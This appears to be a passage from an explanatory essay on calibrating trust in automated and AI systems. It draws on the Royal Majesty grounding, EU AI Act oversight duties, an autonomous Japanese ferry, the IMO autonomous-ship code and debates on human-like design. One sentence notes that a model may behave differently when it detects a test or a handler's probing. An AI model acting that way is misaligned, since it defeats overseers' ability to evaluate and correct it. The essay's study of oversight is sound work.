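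Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed another 115. Developers said that how closely they examined an agent's action depended on their trust in the agent, the importance of the task, the consequences of the action and how much time they had. The consequences are a good reason to check more or less closely. Time pressure may explain why someone skips a check, but it isn't evidence that the agent will get things right. Salerno and colleagues also warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue rather than a settled preference.

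Earned trust and habit are probably both involved, often in the same person. A developer may stop reading the agent's requests in the first month for good reasons and forget those reasons by the sixth. If the agent changes in the meantime, the habit continues even though the evidence that justified it no longer applies.

### Automation bias and loss of practice

Psychologists who study automation bias distinguish two kinds of error. In an error of omission, people miss a problem because the machine did not alert them. In an error of commission, they follow the machine despite contrary evidence. The officers of the Royal Majesty made both errors. They did not look for a GPS failure because no alarm had sounded, and the second officer believed the display even though he had not seen an expected buoy.

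In her 1983 article *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers often automate a task because they consider people unreliable, and then ask a person to watch the machine. Research on attention suggests that even a motivated person can watch a screen on which little happens for only about half an hour before missing things, so laziness is not enough to explain lapses in monitoring. The autopilot's manufacturer warned in its manual that operators with little to do might fail to monitor the system.

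Bainbridge also argued that automation takes away the practice that supervisors need. Operators who rarely control a process by hand become worse at it, but they have to take over when the machine can no longer control it, which is usually when the task is hardest. They also need to know what has been happening, which is difficult if the machine has been doing the work. Operators get less practice as the system becomes more reliable, so a very reliable system may need more spending on training.

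The grounding illustrates only part of this argument. The captain and the chief officer had spent years on older passenger ships and knew how to navigate without an integrated bridge. They had lost the routine of doing so, but probably not the skill. People who learn their trade alongside automation may never acquire the skill. Salerno and colleagues cite a study by Balepur and colleagues in which students using coding agents did better on their tasks at first but understood the code less well. Such students will later be less able to judge whether an agent's work is sound.

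Most of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues said agents had reduced their workload, but many found supervising the agents mentally demanding.

### What Article 14 asks of human overseers

The EU's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for "high-risk" AI systems, such as many of those used in hiring, credit scoring, education and border control. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, in proportion to the risk. As far as is appropriate, overseers must be able to:

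- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- remain aware of automation bias, which the Act names explicitly;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

When systems identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features, two competent people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Organisations that use high-risk systems must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but amendments adopted that year postponed them. Article 14 now applies from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring programs, and from 2 August 2028 to those in regulated products such as medical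 devices.

The list covers much of what went wrong on the Royal Majesty, but awareness of automation bias is probably its weakest item. The warning in the autopilot's manual did not make the officers check the receiver, and experiments have found that general warnings often do little to improve people's judgment. An overseer who knows about automation bias still needs time, an independent source of information and permission to disagree. The two officials required by the two-person rule need these too. If both look at the same blurred photograph after seeing the same high-confidence match, they may make the same mistake, much as the paper chart repeated the GPS error.

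Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, object to the Act's whole approach to trust. They examined the European Commission's original 2021 proposal, which was meant to encourage the use of AI as well as control its risks. The Commission thought that people would use AI more if they trusted it, so it proposed that high-risk systems pass an assessment before going on sale and that any remaining risks be "acceptable". Laux and colleagues think this treats a system as trustworthy once experts have judged its risks acceptable.

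Laux and colleagues see two main problems with that. First, whether a risk is acceptable is partly a question of values, and the proposal left most of these judgments to the companies that develop the systems. Citizens subject to a system's decisions had no defined role, even though they often cannot opt out when a public authority uses it. Second, they argue that passing a test once does not keep a system trustworthy, which takes continuing checks, communication and accountability from both its maker and the institution that uses it.

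They also point out that researchers do not know whether trust leads people to accept a technology's risks or follows from accepting them. If people accept the risks because they trust the regulator, the Act will work only if they already trust those who enforce it. If they trust the regulator because they like the technology, a certificate may change very little.

The criticism of one-off approval is somewhat too strong for the law as adopted, which requires providers to keep monitoring high-risk systems after sale and gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that affect them. The question of who decides what is acceptable remains. The Post Office, for example, was satisfied with Horizon for years while its errors harmed subpostmasters.

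### People as handlers of opaque AI

*AI, Trust, and Teaming* proposes a different model of supervision, mainly for military AI, in which an AI system whose workings nobody can fully see is compared to a trained dog. A handler cannot look inside the dog's mind, but after months of training together can often sense when the dog is about to misbehave. On this view, familiarity matters more than transparency, and people should see themselves as handlers of such systems rather than users of a tool.

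Under the proposal, future handlers would work with a system throughout its life. They would be present while engineers train it, find out what data it learns from, and try to trick or break it. In the field they would decide when to let it act and be responsible for the results. Afterwards they would help to find and repair faults. The paper acknowledges that the comparison with dogs has limits, since one error can spread through a network of machines, which cannot happen with dogs. Soldiers can also grow too attached to a machine that is meant to be expendable, and the paper mentions one who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to recover a robot.

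Familiarity alone is a doubtful safeguard. The chief officer of the Royal Majesty had spent 30 of the previous 36 months on the ship, and he did not question the system partly because it had long been reliable. A handler's feeling that something is wrong is a form of intuitive trust or distrust, and it is likely to be accurate only if the handler has seen many failures and learned about them promptly. The suggestion that handlers should try to break the system is therefore the most valuable part of the proposal. An officer who had once unplugged the antenna as a test would have discovered that the map kept running as though the antenna were still connected.

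This approach suits a bomb-disposal robot that stays with the same team for years better than a commercial AI model. Very few customers can attend the training of a large language model, and its maker may replace it within months. The handler's feel for the old version could then be misleading. A model that behaves differently when it detects a test may also behave differently when its handler is trying to trick it.

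Making handlers responsible means that somebody must answer for what the system does. But the Post Office also made responsibility clear, by requiring subpostmasters to make good the shortfalls in their branches. They could not see the error records, correct the software or refuse to use it. Handlers can fairly be blamed for an AI system's mistakes only if they can see its record of failures and have the authority to keep it switched off.

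## Designing automated systems so that trust follows evidence

Handlers can see and do only what a system's designers allow. Designers decide whether a fault sets off an alarm, whether anyone keeps a list of past failures, and how long it takes to check an answer. Saariluoma and colleagues wrote their 2019 paper largely for designers, and it offers a method for working out what evidence people need before they should trust a technology.

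### Five parts of an action

The method starts from the "technology-supported action", which is anything a person does with the help of a tool or machine. Mending a staircase with a hammer counts, and so does running a nuclear power station. Saariluoma and colleagues divide every such action into five parts and ask what would justify trust in each:

- the goal, such as getting from one place to another;
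- the agent, meaning the person who acts, such as a surgeon;
- the artefact, meaning the tool, machine or program;
- the object, meaning whatever the action affects, such as the surgeon's patient;
- the context, which shapes the action without being its target, as wind does for a flight.

The paper discusses the goal as the first part, but its summary lists "action" there instead. People can accept a goal but object to the action taken to achieve it. Nobody objects to keeping an island supplied, for example, but a ferry company could do so by sailing with nobody on board who can launch a lifeboat. It is safer to ask about both the goal and the action.

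On this account, trusting an action means trusting each of its parts. If each of the five parts held up on 99% of voyages, independently of the others, all five would hold up together on only about 95%. In practice the parts affect each other, since a good crew can make up for a poor sensor and a storm can make both fail. The method therefore gives designers a list of questions rather than a score.

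The five parts come from Life-Based Design, an approach that Jaana Leikas set out in 2009 and developed with Saariluoma and José Cañas in a 2016 book. Designers who use it consider people's lives as a whole, not only the moments when they use a device. For a ferry, that would include an islander's hospital appointments and a deckhand's job as well as the controls on the bridge. According to the paper, a standing list of questions should save designers from starting afresh on every project. That is plausible, but the paper offers only arguments for the method and no test of whether teams that use it build systems people trust more accurately.

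When the authors apply the method to autonomous technology, they find the artefact the most problematic part. They expect the objects of action to stay much the same, because people will still need goods moved. This is true of containers but less so of passengers, who fall ill, panic and need help to leave a burning ship, so removing the crew changes what happens to them. The authors also stress context, citing automated parcel deliveries in San Francisco, which caused so many problems that the community had to make rules for them, and nuclear power, which lost people's trust through negligence.

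### A ferry that can steer itself

In a demonstration in December 2018, a few months after the paper was presented in Finland, Rolls-Royce and the operator Finferries sailed a Finnish car ferry, the Falco, without help from its crew and brought it back by remote control. Japan has since put an automated ferry on a regular route.

The Olympia Dream Seto, a 66-metre ferry, carries up to 500 passengers between Okayama and the island of Shodoshima, through busy water full of islands and reefs. The Nippon Foundation's *World’s 1st Automated Passenger Ferry (MASS) Enters Commercial Service* (2025) reports that Japan has more than 400 inhabited remote islands and too few crew to serve them easily. The foundation finances the project, so it is one of the invested parties whose word is not enough by the 2019 paper's standard. But Japan's transport ministry also inspected the ship twice. In July 2025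 it approved the design on condition that people took part in every task of the automated system. It certified the ferry as an autonomous ship that December, after demonstration sailings that had begun in June, according to Baird Maritime's *Autonomous navigation system retrofit completed on Japanese ferry serving the Seto Inland*.

Accounts differ on how autonomously the ferry then ran. The foundation announced in December that the ferry had entered commercial service with technology equivalent to "Level 4", a term from self-driving cars for automation that needs no human intervention within a set area and conditions. Kyodo News' *Passenger ferry in western Japan to run autonomously in world 1st* (2025) reported that the ferry had begun operating "semi-autonomously". The foundation's *World's First Fully Autonomous Passenger Ferry to Start Commercial Service in Japan* said in January 2026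 that fully autonomous operation would start "shortly". VOI's *World's First Autonomous Ferry Starts Serving Japanese Society* adds that crew stay on board to monitor the voyage and handle emergencies.

All of this could be true if the certificate allowed more automation than the ferry used at first. But a passenger who saw only the headlines might think the ship was steering itself when an officer was. Nobody can learn much from the ferry's safety record without knowing who or what was in control on each crossing.

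At the press announcement, the foundation's executive director, Mitsuyuki Unno, said the most important thing was "a solid track record of success". A track record takes a long time to prove much about rare accidents. If the ferry makes 3,000 crossings a year, a year without a serious accident shows, with 95% confidence, only that the accident rate is below about one in 1,000 crossings. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about 1,000 years without a serious accident.

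The record would also reflect the performance of the ship and its crew together. If officers took over 30 times in that year, the lack of accidents would not show that the ferry could have operated safely without them. The takeovers would be more informative, because engineers could replay each one in a simulator to see whether the automated system would have avoided the danger. NYK (2026), a Japanese shipping company, reports that engineers on the same programme already use simulation in the design phase.

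### What the international code adds

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted a voluntary safety code for autonomous ships in May 2026, and it took effect on 1 July. The code covers only cargo ships, so it does not apply to the Japanese ferry. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human* (2026), governments will first gain experience with the voluntary code. The agency expects to adopt a binding code by July 2030 and bring it into force in January 2032.

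The text, in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* (2026), is still a useful guide to the evidence a ferry would need. Its central idea is the "operational envelope", a description of what the ship can do and its limits, including the area, traffic, weather and connection to shore. A ship that leaves its envelope should enter a "fallback state" planned in advance, which for a ferry might mean stopping and holding its position. It should also be able to notify the crew and remote operators. Inspectors would have to test whether people on a working bridge notice the signal, because an alert can be as brief as the one-second chirp from the Royal Majesty's GPS receiver.

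Under the code, a human master stays responsible for the ship, even from ashore. Crew and remote operators should always be ready to take over, and should have "ample time and sufficient information" to do so. This is hard to achieve. Rousi, von Koskull and Roto (2024), in *Humane Autonomous Technology*, recall the self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in March 2018 even though a safety driver was at the wheel. The table below applies the five parts to a ferry like the Olympia Dream Seto whose owner wants to sail it with a smaller crew or none.

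| Part | Claim that people trust | Evidence for it | Who should supply it | Sign to withdraw trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal and action | The company automates to keep a safe service running, and only within approved limits | Staffing plan; log of who or what steered each crossing | Ferry company, with checks by the transport ministry | Automated crossings outside the limits; crew cuts before the tests are complete |
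| Agent | The master and remote operators notice trouble and take over in time | Results of unannounced takeover drills | Inspectors who run the drills | Slow or missed takeovers; a second ship for the same operator without a new review |
| Artefact | The system detects boats and rocks, and stops safely when it cannot cope | Sea trials with planted faults; simulator replays of real takeovers | Developer for the data, an independent laboratory for repeat tests | New software without new tests; a failure nobody can explain |
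| Object | Passengers arrive unhurt, even after a fire | Evacuation drills with the planned crew and a realistic mix of passengers | Ferry company, with safety inspectors watching | A drill that takes too long |
| Context | Traffic, weather and the link to shore stay within what the tests covered | Traffic counts, wind records and records of lost connections | Coastguard, weather service, and local residents and fishing crews | A new shipping route; repeated loss of the link |

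IMO itself gives the operator with a second ship as an example of a change that may require a review. The code also calls for new surveys after major software updates that could affect a system's stability. This matters for rational trust because a crossing under last year's software is weaker evidence about this year's version.

Several rows depend on each other. A ferry can safely stop in mid-channel if traffic is light and somebody can reach it, but the same fallback state may be dangerous in other conditions. For this reason, the code calls for independent layers of protection and for designers to consider events that could affect several systems at once, such as a lightning strike that disables both the radar and the link to shore.

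### Names, voices and the word "I"

Passengers will not see most of this evidence, but they will hear the ferry's announcements. One might be, "I'm Seto, and I'll take good care of you today." This invites moral trust, which no test of the steering could support. Another might tell passengers that the automatic system is steering and that Captain Mori is on the bridge and can take over, all of which a passenger could check.

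Some evidence supports the advice to choose names that do not exaggerate: American drivers thought hands-free driving was safer with "Autopilot" than with systems under other names. The case against friendly voices and first-person speech is weaker. Recent experiments found that human-like presentation had little effect on how much people relied on factual answers. The main experimental reason for caution is the 2016 finding that people were slower to revise their trust in a human-like agent after it made errors, and the rest of the case is argument.

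Current laws mostly require disclosure. Since August 2026 the EU's AI Act has required providers to design chatbots and similar systems to tell people they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The Act also bans deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm. A California law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires operators to tell users that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person could be misled. Operators must also remind users they know to be minors at least every three hours.

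These rules still allow a machine to use a name, a pleasant voice and the word "I". They also do not cover performance, so a user who knows that an adviser is an AI system still does not know whether it gets one answer in ten wrong or one in a thousand.

### Is human-like design deceptive?

In 2010 a group of British robotics researchers drew up principles saying that robots should not be designed deceptively to exploit vulnerable users, and that a robot's machine nature should be transparent. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman has likewise argued that machines should not call themselves "I". Amugongo and colleagues argue that designers violate norms of respect and honesty in their relationship with users if a design encourages emotional attachment that leads to deception or manipulation. On this view, telling users that the product is AI does not excuse the designers, because people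 can become attached to something they know is a machine.

A human-like machine may also seem to carry responsibility that belongs to its makers. Everett and colleagues call this "agency laundering". They cite a simulated drone-strike task in which people felt less responsible for their decisions when AI helped them. That experiment is about AI assistance and does not show that a human-like manner strengthens the effect.

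Defenders reply that people can respond to a character without being fooled. The psychologist Herbert Clark and the linguist Kerstin Fischer proposed in 2023 that people treat social robots as depictions of agents, much as they treat puppets or actors. A theatre audience can cry over Juliet while knowing that the actress is unharmed. Shevlin pointed out that treating an assistant as a helpful agent with goals is also a good way to predict what it will do.

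Experiments support human-like features in teaching. Richard Mayer and colleagues reported in 2003 that students solved problems better after hearing a lesson in a human voice than in a machine voice. The difference may have been due to the machine voices of the time, since Scotty Craig and Noah Schroeder found in 2017 that a modern synthetic voice worked as well as a human one. A 2013 review by Paul Ginns and colleagues found that people also learned more from conversational text than from formal text.

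None of these benefits seems to require a machine that claims to have feelings. A tutoring program can address a pupil as "you" and explain fractions in a natural voice without saying that it is proud of her. Designers can avoid much of the conflict by keeping the conversational style and dropping claims that nobody can test. This recommendation rests on both experiments on learning and an argument about honesty, and as far as the experiments show, pupils would lose nothing by it.

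It does not help with companion apps, where the appearance of affection is often the point. The comparison with theatre is also weakest there, because a play ends after two hours, but a lonely person may talk to a companion every evening for years. A small child or someone with dementia may not keep in mind that the companion is a depiction. A designer could reasonably allow a sympathetic character in a game but refuse it in a product for people with dementia.

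### Showing limits and past failures

Information about a system's limits is most useful when people have to act on it. If a ferry may steer itself in winds up to 15 metres per second, the bridge display could show the current wind speed next to that figure. The officer could then see the wind approaching the limit and prepare to take over. A sentence deep in the manual would not give this warning, as the Tesla crash in Florida showed.

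Designers need to report past failures with more care, because people can overreact to a single mistake, and an explanation of why mistakes happen can restore their trust even when they should stay wary. A fair notice would give the number of failures, the number of attempts and the conditions. An officer who reads "The system misjudged another boat's course three times in 3,000 crossings, each time in fog" learns how often to expect trouble and when. Designers should also report whether anyone has fixed the fault and how many crossings in fog have followed, because "We have resolved the issue" would reassure readers just as much if the repair had failed.

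Experiments support parts of this. People respond to a stated accuracy figure, and they can learn when to doubt a system if they find out promptly whether it was right. The advice to give the conditions along with the count comes from reasoning about probabilities, not from a trial with ships' officers. Explaining how a system works internally is less certain to help. Everett and colleagues describe the evidence on whether such explanations raise trust as mixed, and suggest that explanations matter more for a program that advises on parole than for one that makes pictures.

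Designers also have to keep the records. Under the code for autonomous ships, operators should store logged data for at least 30 days. That may be enough for an accident investigation, but at 3,000 crossings a year it covers only about 250. A fault that appears once in 1,000 crossings would usually be missing from the log, and nobody could tell whether the system was slowly getting worse. Operators can delete the raw data after a month if they keep a permanent count of crossings, takeovers and failures.

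### Making checks cheap

People check more when checking is easy, and cheaper checks also make more systems worth using. When a check costs 5 euros, using a program like the customs one described earlier and checking its output is the best choice if the program is right between 90% and 98.6% of the time. Halving the cost to 2.50 euros would widen that range to between 85% and 99.3%.

A ferry's detection system might make its output easy to check by showing a camera picture of the sea with a box around every boat it has detected. An officer could then see at a glance if it had missed a fishing boat. The path drawn through a maze in the experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues was easy to check in the same way. A list of detected boats with their coordinates would contain the same information, but the officer would have to compare it with the sea line by line.

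The check must also be independent of the system being checked. If the detection system relies on a camera with salt on its lens, looking at that camera's picture is little help. Looking out of the window or at a separate radar would reveal more. The experiments support making checks easy, but the case for independence comes from accidents such as the grounding of the Royal Majesty and from ordinary engineering reasoning.

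Even an easy check takes attention. Everett and colleagues report that people are more likely to trust AI when demanding tasks use up their mental resources. An officer who is docking the ferry, answering the radio and watching a passenger climb a railing will probably not study the boxes. Designers should therefore test a check under the heaviest workload they expect, and the company may need a second officer when the workload is that heavy.

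### Evidence from outside the developer

Another reason to seek evidence from outside, as the 2019 paper recommends, is that insiders' interests can affect how they judge the evidence. Everett and colleagues cite research in which people were less likely to see an AI's unfair decision as unjust when they benefited from it. A ferry company that saves a crew's wages by automating may honestly judge a near miss to be minor, which is a reason for someone else to classify it.

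Under the ship code, the government that registers the ship, or an organisation it recognises, issues the certificate. Governments and accident investigators can ask for the logged data. Passengers would need something more public, such as a short annual report with the number of automated crossings, takeovers and failed drills.

Certificates and labels can mislead. Everett and colleagues warn of "machine washing", in which developers use a badge for trustworthy AI to win trust they have not earned, as some companies do with green labels. A badge is harder to misuse this way if it links to test results that critics can examine.

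Hiring an outside auditor partly meets the 2019 paper's requirement. But if the company chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor's independence depends on whether it can see unfavourable results, publish them and keep its contract. The subject of the audit also matters, because checking internal controls can show that a company follows its own safety procedures but not how many customs forms its model gets wrong. For a clerk to learn that, someone outside the company has to test the model on customs forms.

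Useful outside evidence can also come from people without a formal role. Amugongo and colleagues want developers to involve communities throughout a system's life, and they discuss work that calls for a record of who took part and how their values influenced the design. On Shodoshima, fishing crews may know where small boats gather before dawn, which an inspector visiting at noon would miss. Amugongo and colleagues argue for involving communities on the grounds of good relationships, but the ferry project has a simpler reason to do it, because the fishing crews have data that the sensors' designers need.

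### Should designers try to raise trust?

Saariluoma and colleagues claim that people accept new technology only if they trust it. Distrust can do harm. For example, if islanders refuse to board a safe automated ferry and there is no crew for an ordinary one, they may lose their link to the mainland. Everett and colleagues, who are wary of promoting trust, agree that people will get the benefits of AI in farming or disaster relief only if they trust it.

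The opposing view is that designers should aim only for trust that matches the facts, which ergonomics researchers have studied as "calibrated trust" since the 1980s. Beltrão and colleagues describe a later change in the wider study of how people use computers. Raising trust was crucial when companies first had to persuade people to adopt new technology, but now that systems are everywhere, excessive trust has become a problem too. Everett and colleagues argue that it matters more for AI to deserve trust than to receive it. They cite harm from overtrust in experiments on financial decisions and on telling enemy fighters from civilians. They also warn that companies can use research on what raises trust to make products seem better than they are.

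The claim that people accept only what they trust is too strong. An islander whose only way to reach the hospital is an automated ferry will take it even if she distrusts the software. The ferry company could therefore report high acceptance while many of its passengers were frightened.

When people trust a good system too little, raising their trust also makes it more accurate. The two aims conflict when the system is poor, or when nobody yet knows how good it is. In both cases, a designer can ask whether a measure would still raise trust if the system were worse. Publishing the number of takeovers would raise trust in a reliable ferry and lower it in an unreliable one, whereas a cheerful mascot would raise trust in both equally. This test applies the definition of warranted trust by Jacovi and colleagues, so it too is based on argument, although a company could check it by showing people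 records of better and worse systems.

Supporters of raising trust might point out, probably rightly, that hardly anyone reads takeover figures and that people learn to trust a ferry by riding on it. Keeping a crew on board at first lets passengers get used to the automation at little risk. But a commuter's 100 crossings without an accident rule out only an accident rate above about 3% per crossing, which would be a terrible rate for a ferry. Most people will feel comfortable long before their rides have given them good evidence that the ferry is safe. The company should therefore base decisions about removing the crew on drills, planted faults and takeovers, not on how relaxed passengers have become.

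Accurate trust in a technology also does not settle whether a community should want it. Everett and colleagues give the example of an AI that teaches and marks as well as a human teacher. It would not follow that schools should replace teachers with it. Similarly, an islander may believe that the automated ferry is as safe as the old one and still want a crew on it, because the deckhands are neighbours who need the work and who help older passengers up the ramp. More safety data would not address those reasons.
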